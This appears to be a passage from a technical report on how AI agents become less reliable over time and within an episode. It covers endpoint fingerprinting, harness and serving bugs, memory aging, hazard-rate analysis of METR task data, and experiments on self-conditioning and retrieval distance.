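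In controlled tests with hourly fingerprints, the monitor detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next fingerprint. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. On live services, the Kimi K2 model was perfectly stable when served by its maker, Moonshot, but at another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint triggered an alarm. A third provider, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm in December 2025 matched a move to new hardware after a machine failed.

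| Method | What it reads | Requests per check | Result on live endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 10 in controlled tests | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in over four months |
| Border inputs | One token | 15 | 8 changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days |
| Behavioural fingerprints | Short replies | 800 | From no changes to almost constant change, depending on the provider |

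All three methods compare an endpoint with its own past. *KBF* (2026) points out that this works badly for resold access, where the reseller may change the underlying service too often for a stable history to form. The DeepInfra result raises a related problem, since an alarm that goes off at every check does not help anyone decide when to investigate.

These probes also test only part of an agent. They go directly to the model with a very short context, bypassing the harness and stored memory. Because the context is so short, they don't detect decline caused by a long transcript when the system is unchanged.

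### A serving fault that follows a conversation

Anthropic has published two accounts of declines in quality that its own tests failed to catch. Users noticed the first decline in August 2025. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's running log of the incident, describes one bug that affected a small share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, with more impact from August 29. Another bug affected some Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from August 26 to September 5.

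The later technical report described three bugs, none of which involved the model's weights. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, a misconfiguration of some servers corrupted output, and a compiler bug interfered with the choice of tokens.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline "in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the passage Willison (2025) quotes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. This kind of fault is also hard to see in an average score. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of the technical report, states that the routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if all of these had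 failed, a test's average score would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

The same summary describes the routing as "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. A conversation could therefore go well for 40 messages, reach a faulty server at the 41st and stay bad. The user would see the agent get worse during the conversation, although the conversation's length was not the cause.

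### The bug that made Claude Code forgetful

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Requests sent directly to the API were unaffected.

| In effect (2026) | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits |
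| March 26 to April 10 | Earlier reasoning cleared from sessions after an idle hour | Faster resumption |
| April 16 to April 20 | Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in final replies | Less wordy output |

The March 26 change is the most instructive, because its effects looked so much like within-episode degradation. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's written reasoning in the context, so the model can see at later steps why it made an edit or called a tool. To save computation, Anthropic's servers also cache recently processed context, but the cache expires when a session is inactive. After an hour's break, the servers have to process the whole context again. Anthropic therefore decided to remove old reasoning once, when a session resumed after such a break, to reduce the amount of text to process.

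Once a session had been idle for an hour, the code discarded all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current piece of work was lost. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

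Suppose the ledger agent has this fault. On Monday it holds back an invoice because the supplier's bank details look wrong, and it records this in its reasoning. On Tuesday the context still contains the invoice and the decision but not the reasoning, so the agent may well release the payment when the supplier sends a reminder.

The bug passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trial use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions resumed after being idle for an hour, so tests that ran without a break could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One existed only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and unintentionally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find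 and confirm the cause. When it later had two models review the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7, given all the relevant repositories, found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The bug caused changes on both of the report's time scales, calendar time and time within a session. It was introduced on March 26, and comparing resumed sessions from before and after that date would reveal it as a harness change. But a session on April 1 ran on the same faulty software from beginning to end and still got worse partway through. Starting a new session would have helped, as it would if the transcript had grown too long, so a user could easily have blamed the transcript's length. A fixed probe would not have corrected that mistake, because the API was working normally and a probe never sits idle for an hour.

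Such faults are common enough to have their own categories in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), a catalogue of bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. One category covers agents that lose their state unexpectedly, and another covers tools that fail to carry earlier context forward.

OpenAI looked into similar complaints about Codex and found no single large cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and that a bug in token selection, which made the model switch languages mid-sentence, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found that a growing share of sessions used compaction, and that performance fell with each compaction in a session. Codex may therefore have seemed worse from one month to the next partly because people were using it differently, though the team did not say how much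 of the decline this explained.

### Memory that outlives the episode

Stored memory is a special case, because it can change without anyone releasing anything. If the ledger agent saves notes about suppliers and loads them every month, each episode starts with a slightly different context from the last. Writing Mₑ for the memory at the start of episode e and Hₑ for what happens during that episode, the harness applies an update rule U:

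Mₑ₊₁ = U(Mₑ, Hₑ)

Errors caused by memory depend on how many episodes the agent has been through. They can be present at step 1 of an episode, and they persist after a restart.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) calls this "agent aging" and divides it into four mechanisms. In *compression aging*, the agent drops details when it writes or rewrites its notes. In *interference aging*, the right fact is still in memory, but the agent uses a similar one instead, such as another supplier's payment terms. In *revision aging*, a fact has changed, but the agent answers with an old value. In *maintenance aging*, the agent loses stored facts after an operation on the system, such as a change of model.

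The researchers generated artificial histories for six kinds of assistant, including a research assistant and a project manager's knowledge base. They tested ten memory designs with GPT and Claude models in more than 400 runs, each 50 to 200 sessions long. In the main experiments, each history had 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens. At ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50, the agent answered questions from its memory, and a program checked the answers against a key.

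The study measures each mechanism separately. Compression is the share of facts missing from the memory at session 50. Interference is the fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts that are still stored. Revision is the share of changed facts for which the agent gives a version other than the current one. For maintenance, the researchers replaced the model that writes the memory at session 30 and counted the extra facts lost, compared with a run without the replacement. These are some of the results with GPT-6 Luna:

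| Memory design | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the raw history | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Keeps a running summary | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Repeatedly consolidates its notes | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Lets the model manage its own notes | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

A memory design that keeps everything returns old or similar entries when searched. One that keeps rewriting its notes stays current on changing facts but forgets the stable ones. A stronger model improves only the memory steps that the model itself performs. The design that searches the raw history had an interference loss of 0.37 with both the stronger model and the much weaker GPT-4o mini, because the search often failed to find the right passage. For self-managed notes, the stronger model cut the compression loss from 0.76 to 0.09.

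The study describes aging as a general property of long-lived agents, but some of the losses it measured were close to zero. With Claude Haiku 5.5 and self-managed notes, the losses were 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.00. A well-matched model and memory design can therefore avoid nearly all of the measured decline over 50 sessions. However, the histories were artificial, and direct questions are easier than real work. When the researchers set tasks that depended on a remembered fact, such as writing an email to "my gym", accuracy was lower from the earliest sessions. Most of the failed replies still looked complete.

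Replacing the model had little effect on memory designs that store items separately and search them. But in one design that rewrites its notes, switching from Claude Haiku 4.5 to another model erased a further 64% of the facts stored early on. A model that is stronger overall can lose more facts when it takes over such a memory. Testing a new model only with an empty memory would not reveal this.

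To find where a failure arises, the researchers repeat the same questions with parts of the memory system replaced by perfect ones. The agent first works normally, then receives the relevant items from its own memory without having to search, and finally receives the relevant passages from the original history. If accuracy is 50%, 70% and 90% in the three conditions, search accounts for 20 points of error, writing to memory for 20, and the model's use of the evidence for 10.

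Under the definitions used here, most of this aging is a system change in the memory. Revision aging also needs a change in the world, since a note about a supplier's address becomes outdated only when the supplier moves, but the failure to update the note is a fault in the memory.

### Weights that change during a run

The four sites are easiest to tell apart when the system stays fixed during each episode, but it can change partway through. At the rate in the log-probability study, about one month-long episode in fourteen would include a flagged change at the endpoint the agent uses. If the vendor releases new weights while the ledger agent is at step 200, the new model continues from a transcript that the old one wrote. This is still a system change because it reaches every agent on that endpoint on the same date.

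An agent that trains itself as it works is harder to classify. Suppose that after each invoice the harness uses the manager's corrections for one step of training:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + Δₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights at step k, and Δₖ is the adjustment that the training makes. If these adjustments do harm, errors increase over the run because of the agent's own history, as they do when an agent with fixed weights declines as its transcript grows. The training is still a system change, because the same context would get a different reply at step 200 than at step 1.

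The classification matters for the repair. Clearing the context leaves the altered weights in place, and restoring the original weights leaves the long context. Someone who has saved both can separate the two effects by giving the same test invoices to all four combinations. The error rates might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Empty context | Context from step 200 |
|---|---|---|
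| Weights from step 1 | 2% | 5% |
| Weights from step 200 | 6% | 9% |

In this example, the long context adds 3 percentage points and the training adds 4. If the last figure were 20% instead of 9%, these two effects together would not explain it, and the new weights would be making the agent worse at handling long contexts in particular.

A fixed probe compares only the two cells with an empty context. Log-probability tracking could in principle detect the training, since it detected one step of ordinary fine-tuning on small models. But an agent that learns on the job might well use LoRA because it needs fewer resources, and the method was much weaker at detecting LoRA training.

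A reset doesn't settle the question either, because its effect depends on whether the harness restores the original weights. If it does, the next episode starts as the last one did, but if it keeps the trained weights, the harm carries over, as a wrong note in memory would.

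## What counts as within-episode degradation, and why failure on longer tasks does not prove it

Within-episode degradation occurs when an agent becomes less reliable during an episode even though its weights, serving software, harness and memory all stay the same. For example, it may handle its 350th invoice less reliably than its fifth. Agents would fail more on long tasks than on short ones even if every step were equally reliable, so that difference does not prove degradation, though people often infer it.

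### A formal definition

Let q(k, d) be the probability that the agent gets a step right when the step comes at position k and has difficulty d, while the deployed system stays fixed. It is an average over the contexts c(e, k) that different episodes produce by step k. The agent degrades between an earlier position j and a later position k if

q(k, d) < q(j, d)

with the same d on both sides. If the ledger agent correctly handles 99% of small domestic invoices near step 5 and 96% of the same kind near step 350, it has degraded by three percentage points. The decline may level off later. Any cause that works through the context counts, whether it is the context's length, its subject matter or the mistakes in it.

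The hard part is keeping d the same. Şenol points out that questions may get harder over a long conversation, so a fall in accuracy can come from the questions rather than the context. For example, if most of the foreign invoices, which are harder, arrive in the last week, the ledger agent's accuracy falls towards the end of the month even though q has not changed for either foreign or domestic invoices.

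Some steps seem difficult only because of their position in the episode. Suppose a credit note arrives at step 300 and cancels an invoice from step 12, which the agent must find in the record of 299 earlier steps. If d included the effort of searching a long transcript, much of what people mean by degradation would be counted as difficulty. Difficulty should instead be judged by how hard the step is when the model receives the same facts in a short context. Matching the credit note to its invoice is easy when the model sees only those two documents, so if the agent does this reliably in a short context but often fails at step 300, the difference is degradation. This comparison is called a fresh-context control.

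### Mistakes that carry over

The definition also depends on what counts as a correct step. The invoice that the ledger agent misposted at step 40 left its balance wrong from then on. A checker that compares each stated balance with the true one will mark every later step wrong, while one that tests whether the agent correctly subtracted the latest invoice from the balance it already had will mark only step 40 wrong.

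*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the second kind of scoring. Its "step accuracy" is the share of runs in which the update from one state to the next is correct, whether or not the earlier state was correct. This is the right measure for q because it doesn't count the same mistake again at every later step.

The choice makes a large difference. Suppose each update is correct with probability 0.99 throughout the episode. Unless mistakes cancel out, the stated balance is right at step k only if all k updates were right, which has probability 0.99ᵏ. That is 90% at step 10, 61% at step 50 and 37% at step 100. The share of correct balances would fall steeply even though the agent hasn't degraded. Şenol's ledger-like dialogues keep difficulty fixed but score each answer against the true one, so the fall from about 0.6 to 0.1 may include mistakes carried over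 from earlier steps.

An old mistake can also make new ones more likely, for instance if the agent starts copying a wrong format from its earlier replies. This does count as degradation, because the later updates are themselves less reliable.

### Compounding

If a task requires n steps, each succeeds independently with probability p, and the agent never repairs a mistake, the whole task succeeds with probability

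S(n) = pⁿ

Because the risk of error compounds across steps, the agent completes 37% of 100-step tasks when p = 0.99. At the same reliability, the ledger agent would get through a 400-invoice month without an error about once in 56 months, even though it handles the last invoice as well as the first.

Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find the task length H at which an agent succeeds with a chosen probability s:

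H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, a per-step reliability of 0.90 gives 7 steps, 0.99 gives 69 and 0.999 gives 693. Two agents can therefore perform almost equally well on single steps but very differently on long tasks, even if neither gets worse as it works. Sinha and colleagues use the formula only for illustration, because real agents sometimes correct their mistakes and their step accuracy may not stay constant.

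Predicting an agent's success on long tasks from its success on short ones can show whether compounding errors alone explain its failures. An agent that completes 90% of 10-step tasks should complete 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of 100-step tasks if its reliability stays constant. A rate of 10% would need another explanation, such as degradation or harder steps late in the task.

### The hazard of failing next

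*Hazard* is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. If S(k) is the share of runs that have not failed by the end of step k, the hazard at that step is

h(k) = 1 − S(k) / S(k − 1)

For example, if 900 of 1,000 runs get through ten steps and 882 get through eleven, the hazard at step 11 is 18/900, or 2%. When every step succeeds with the same probability p, the hazard is always 1 − p. If the hazard rises during a given task while the steps stay equally difficult, the agent is degrading.

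However, a constant hazard doesn't rule out degradation. If a run fails at its first mistake, the hazard describes only runs that have made no mistakes yet. If an agent works steadily until its first mistake and then makes many more, its hazard would be constant, but it would still be degrading by the definition above.

### Ord's half-life and Hamilton's falling hazard

Much of the debate about whether agents' hazard rises or falls uses data from METR, a research organisation that gives AI models software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with 50% success. METR (2026) stresses that the time horizon does not measure how long an AI can work independently. AI models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. A hazard estimated from these data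 is therefore a hazard per minute of human work, which may take an agent one step or twenty.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard is constant. The time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks lasting about 19 minutes. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord also overlaid exponential curves on METR's results for six models, and they fitted about as well overall as METR's own curves, which have one more parameter.

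Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent has to get right, and that agents rarely recover from a mistake. Ord claimed only that a constant hazard is roughly right and that the data did not justify a more complicated model.

Hamilton (2026) then tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here t is human time, λ sets the time scale and κ is the shape. The hazard is proportional to t^(κ − 1), so it is constant if κ = 1, rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with values between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones; for people, κ was 0.37. At κ = 0.6, the hazard falls by 24% each time t doubles. Hamilton concluded that agents "get better over time" rather than accumulating errors and getting worse.

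The result persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), mainly because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, because a two-parameter curve always fits at least as well as its one-parameter special case.

Hamilton had already noted that a task's length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data, which weakens what would otherwise be good news for anyone running long episodes. A better-fitting curve doesn't separate length from difficulty. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for seven. METR (2026), in a note on modelling assumptions, also found that the two kinds of curve were about equally good at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit.

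### Why pooling unequal tasks makes the hazard appear to fall

Suppose that on half of all tasks an agent succeeds at each step with probability 0.99, and on the other half with probability 0.90. Neither figure changes during a task. Pooled success after n steps is

S(n) = ½ · 0.99ⁿ + ½ · 0.90ⁿ

| Steps completed | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Pooled success | Easy tasks' share of surviving runs | Pooled hazard at the next step |
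|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 72% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 87% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 99% | 1.1% |

The average pooled hazard falls from about 4.6% per step over the first ten steps to 1.8% over the next forty. It falls because most runs on hard tasks fail early, which leaves a growing share of runs on easy tasks. An analyst who saw only the pooled column would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable the longer it works.

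The same effect can hide real degradation. Suppose the hazard doubles over 50 steps in each group, from 1% to 2% on easy tasks and from 10% to 20% on hard ones. The pooled hazard still falls from 5.5% to about 2%, because almost all the runs that survive to step 50 are on easy tasks.

Ord had raised this possibility in 2025. People in METR's data had a success rate above 20% on 12-hour tasks, while a constant hazard predicts about 6%. Ord suggested that averaging people of different ability might explain the difference, and added in a footnote that averaging tasks with different hazards could have the same effect on the curves for AI agents. The 2026 post did not discuss this again.

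METR's tasks do differ in this way. METR runs each model several times on each task, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured how often all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome. If success depended only on chance and how long the task takes people, this would happen in about 60% of cases, but it happened in 83%. A model thus tends to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others that take people equally long. Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty for AI models barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so the time a task takes people is an especially poor guide to difficulty in that range.

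Pooling different models can mislead too. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports a pooled hazard with an early spike, although some of the eight models had a nearly flat hazard and others had two peaks.

Errors in the human times also make the hazard appear to fall. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates made without timing anyone are within a factor of four. This noise probably raises the 50% horizon for the most capable models and lowers the 80% horizon, which makes the curve shallower, as a falling hazard would. Occasional failures on very short tasks have a similar effect. When METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon almost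 doubled.

### Mittal's projection to longer tasks

Averaging over unequal cases may also explain some puzzling figures in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026). Mittal tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task and concluded that success usually follows the compounding formula. To illustrate the effect on longer tasks, Mittal uses a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 to project success at the typical lengths of several benchmarks. The projection for eight steps is 0.42, but 0.61⁸ is only about 0.02.

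No other single per-step reliability would produce Mittal's figures either. A success rate of 0.42 at eight steps requires a per-step reliability of 0.90. At that reliability, almost no 100-step tasks would succeed, but the projected success rate for them is 0.24.

This is probably because Mittal calculated success separately for each combination of model and task and then averaged the results, which isn't the same as raising the average reliability to a power. For example, if one combination has a reliability of 1.0 and another has 0.2, their average reliability is 0.6, and 0.6⁸ is about 0.02. But over eight steps the first always succeeds and the second almost never does, so their average success rate is 0.50.

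A mixture of three groups comes close to all five projections if 24% of the combinations have a per-step reliability of 1.0, 27% have 0.95 and 49% have 0.23, for a mean of 0.61.

| Steps | Mittal's projection | 0.61 raised to that power | Average over the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 0.36 | below 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.33 | below 0.001 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.30 | below 0.001 | 0.30 |
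| 100 | 0.24 | below 0.001 | 0.24 |

These groups are invented, and Mittal describes applying the formula to the mean reliability, with no mention of averaging separate results, so the table shows only that averaging could account for the gap. If it does, the figure of 0.24 at 100 steps means that about a quarter of the combinations would succeed nearly every time and almost all the others would fail, not that a typical agent succeeds on a quarter of long tasks. A company would need to know which group its own agent and task belong to, and it can't learn this from the average.

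The projection's average hazard also falls, from about 10% per step over the first eight steps to 0.3% between steps 30 and 100, even though its formula assumes that each combination's hazard is constant.

### What a success curve can and cannot rule out

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the problem is general. METR's standard curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Zhao showed that whenever β is at most 1, a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard produces exactly this curve. More data would not help, because the two explanations predict the same success rate at every length.

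Zhao then allowed the hazard within each task to rise or fall. In this model, a task of length t succeeds with probability

p = exp(−Z · (t/s)ᵃ)

Z is a multiplier that is larger for harder tasks, s is a time scale, and a is the Weibull shape *within* a task. (Zhao calls this shape k, but here k is the step number.) The hazard within a task rises if a is above 1 and falls if a is below 1. Zhao proved that a curve with steepness β is compatible with any value of a at or above β, given a suitable spread of Z. With β = 0.8, for example, the same curve could come from tasks with a slowly falling hazard (a = 0.8), a constant one (a = 1) or a rising one (a = 2).

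The same holds for Hamilton's Weibull curves. A pooled κ of 0.6 means that a is at least 0.6. The hazard within each task therefore can't fall faster than a shape of 0.6 implies, but it could be constant or rising, so κ doesn't show that "agents get better over time".

Within this model, a curve can rule out a falling hazard if β is above 1, which happens when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, is almost exactly on the boundary. Zhao estimated β to be above 1 for 15 of 32 models, including o3 and GPT-5, in the older of METR's two public data releases, but gives no margins of error.

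### The repeated-run test

Running the same task twice provides information that the curve lacks. If a task's success probability is p, two independent runs both succeed with probability p². Squaring p doubles the exponent in Zhao's formula, and multiplying t by 2^(1/a) does exactly the same. Averaged over all tasks, this gives

Pr(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/a) · t)

On a logarithmic axis of task length, the curve for two successes is therefore the single-run curve shifted by 1/a doublings. The shift is one doubling if the hazard is constant, smaller if it rises and larger if it falls.

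In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, two 10-step runs of the same task both succeed with probability ½ · 0.99²⁰ + ½ · 0.90²⁰, or 0.47. A single 20-step run has the same probability of success, so the shift is exactly one doubling. The test therefore correctly indicates a constant hazard, although the pooled curve suggested a falling one.

Two 10-step runs go through steps 1 to 10 twice, while a 20-step run goes through steps 1 to 10 and then 11 to 20. If the later steps are riskier, both short runs succeeding is more likely than the long run succeeding, and the reverse is true if the later steps are safer. The mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't bias the comparison because it is the same on both sides. This reasoning doesn't require the Weibull form. Zhao proved that if a task's average hazard never increases with length, the shift is at least one doubling.

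The test relies on several assumptions:

- Runs of the same task are independent of one another. If runs launched together share a server fault, their outcomes agree too often, which looks like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore also analysed only pairs of runs from different batches, separated by at least an hour without a new run.
- The spread of Z is the same for short tasks and long ones.
- The choice of which tasks to run repeatedly does not distort the mix of difficulty at different lengths.
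- METR's standard curve describes the single-run success rates correctly.
- A task that takes a person two hours behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's data can't test it, because no task appears in them at two lengths.

Random errors in the human times may stretch the shift, which would make a rising hazard harder to detect. Other kinds of timing error don't change the shift.

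### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the test to METR's two public releases, which contain 170 and 228 tasks, with 155 in common. No model's 95% interval for 1/a lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses. The repeated runs therefore provide no evidence that the hazard falls within a task, though they don't rule it out.

For the strongest models, the estimates point to a rising hazard. Zhao looked separately at models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes and counted how many had an interval entirely below 1:

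| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks and all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to 240 minutes | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | Not possible | 0 of 6 |

For GPT-5 in the older release, the shift between batches was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. Succeeding twice on a task was therefore about as likely as succeeding once on a task 23% longer. With a constant hazard, the second task would have to be twice as long as the first.

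The last two rows are a reason for caution because, in the newer release, the result disappears when the analysis uses only measured times or only estimated ones. This is partly because smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also change. The median of 1/a over all eligible models is 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with measured times and 0.98 with estimated times. Zhao suggests timing errors and differences between the groups of tasks as possible causes but could not tell which was responsible. The older release gives a more consistent result, but Zhao did not split its between-batch analysis by whether the human times were measured or estimated.

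Correlation between runs could also produce a false result. In the newer release, the outcomes of a strong model's runs would need a leftover correlation of 0.26 to 0.65, depending on the model, to bring its estimate back to a constant hazard. Zhao found no sign of extra agreement within batches, but the check would usually miss a correlation of 0.1 and can't detect correlation between runs in different batches.

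Even if the result is correct, it shows that the hazard rises as the agent works through a task only under the prefix assumption. Without that assumption, two-hour tasks may simply be more than twice as difficult for an AI as one-hour tasks. Even with it, a rising hazard is evidence of degradation only if the later parts of a task are no harder than the earlier ones. In software work the later parts may well be harder, since an agent often has to write a program before it can debug it. In terms of the definition, d may rise along with k, and METR's data show only whether the whole task succeeded.

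Zhao concludes that settling the matter requires testing agents on the same task at several lengths. An experimenter could run an agent several times each on the first part of a task, a longer part, and the whole task. They could also plant errors in some runs to see how the agent's own mistakes affect its later steps.

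## Experiments that measure decline within an episode

An agent can become less reliable late in a run because its context is too long or the fact it needs is too far back. The context may also be full of the agent's own mistakes or failed attempts, or compaction may have removed an instruction. These causes grow together in an ordinary run, so researchers can't separate them using only a log of falling accuracy. They can separate some of them by asking the agent the same question after different histories.

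The popular name for the decline, *context rot*, doesn't distinguish the causes either. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the harm that comes as the context gets longer. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model that fails a problem it could otherwise solve because its context contains its own flawed reasoning, which could happen in a fairly short context.

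### Keeping or removing the model's replies

In the simpler of Şenol's two experiments, the model receives either the whole conversation so far or only the user's messages, without its own replies. The experiment uses 48 arithmetic word problems from a benchmark by Laban and colleagues, each split into four to nine pieces that arrive in separate messages. According to Şenol, Laban and colleagues found that models lost a lot of accuracy when a task arrived in pieces, because they committed to an answer too early and then stuck to it.

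| Model | Success with replies kept | Success with replies removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 | 0.896 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.063 | 0.354 | 0.29 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.854 | 0.958 | 0.10 (not significant) |

Mistral-7B often failed by replying to the last message that it needed more information, as it had throughout the conversation, even though it now had everything it needed. Removing the replies also shortens the context, so Şenol attributes the difference to keeping the replies and not specifically to their content. With at most nine short messages, though, length is unlikely to explain a loss this large.

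### Planting errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's replies to find out whether their content matters. In their task, the model receives a dictionary that gives each of a set of English words a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word and adds that word's number to a running total. If the total is 40 and the new word is worth −15, the correct reply is 25.

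They first let seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, work normally and answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Compounding doesn't fully explain this, because the share of correct updates also fell as the conversation went on.

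The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, controlling what share of them were wrong. When every earlier reply was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, which suggests that the length of the context itself reduces accuracy. When more of the earlier replies were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 was lower still. Sinha and colleagues call this additional loss *self-conditioning*. A plausible cause is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong totals is most likely to continue with another wrong total.

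Larger models degrade much less with length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse when the history contained errors.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, did not self-condition. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh, and its written reasoning did not refer to its previous answers. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not eliminate self-conditioning.

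Telling the model to check its previous total first did not stop the decline either. It helped the Gemma 3 models early on, but the checks used up the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes while checking.

It is harder to say how often self-conditioning affects agents at work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld looked like self-conditioning, because the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it never knew the right action, so these percentages are much weaker evidence than the experiment with planted errors.

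### Distance and irrelevant text

An agent can keep a running total using only the latest value, but many jobs also require it to find something from much earlier, such as an invoice that a supplier has sent twice. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested both abilities in the same run. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records, one per step. For each record, it wrote a count of the records so far and added two numbers, but if the record's code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate. Serval ran the test 20 times and scored each part separately.

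The counter was right in all 8,000 steps. Addition errors were 1.3 times as frequent after step 200 as before, but the interval runs from 0.82 to 2.3, so the increase could be due to chance. Recognition of duplicates clearly declined. The hazard of a first error in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it.

When the original was 5 or 40 steps back, the model detected duplicates about as well after step 200 as before, missing 7 of 120 before and 4 of 100 after. Most of its misses after step 200 were duplicates whose originals were further back. It missed 20 of 80 when the original was 150 steps back and 8 of 80 when it was 300 steps back. It also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after.

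Both kinds of error count as within-episode degradation because the comparison is easy until records accumulate. But they affect only one part of the job, so an agent like this might keep subtracting invoices correctly all month while its checks for double billing got steadily worse. An average over all its work would partly hide that decline.

Serval also inserted a block of irrelevant text before every step. The counter then failed in all 20 runs, while errors in the additions didn't clearly increase. In another test, Serval secretly added 10 to one counter value in the history at around step 100. The model kept counting from the wrong value in all 20 runs. When a short reminder of the exact count came before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps each time.

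After the planted error, the model still added 1 correctly at every step, so only a checker that examined the counts themselves would have detected a collapse.

### Tracking a changing state for 100 turns

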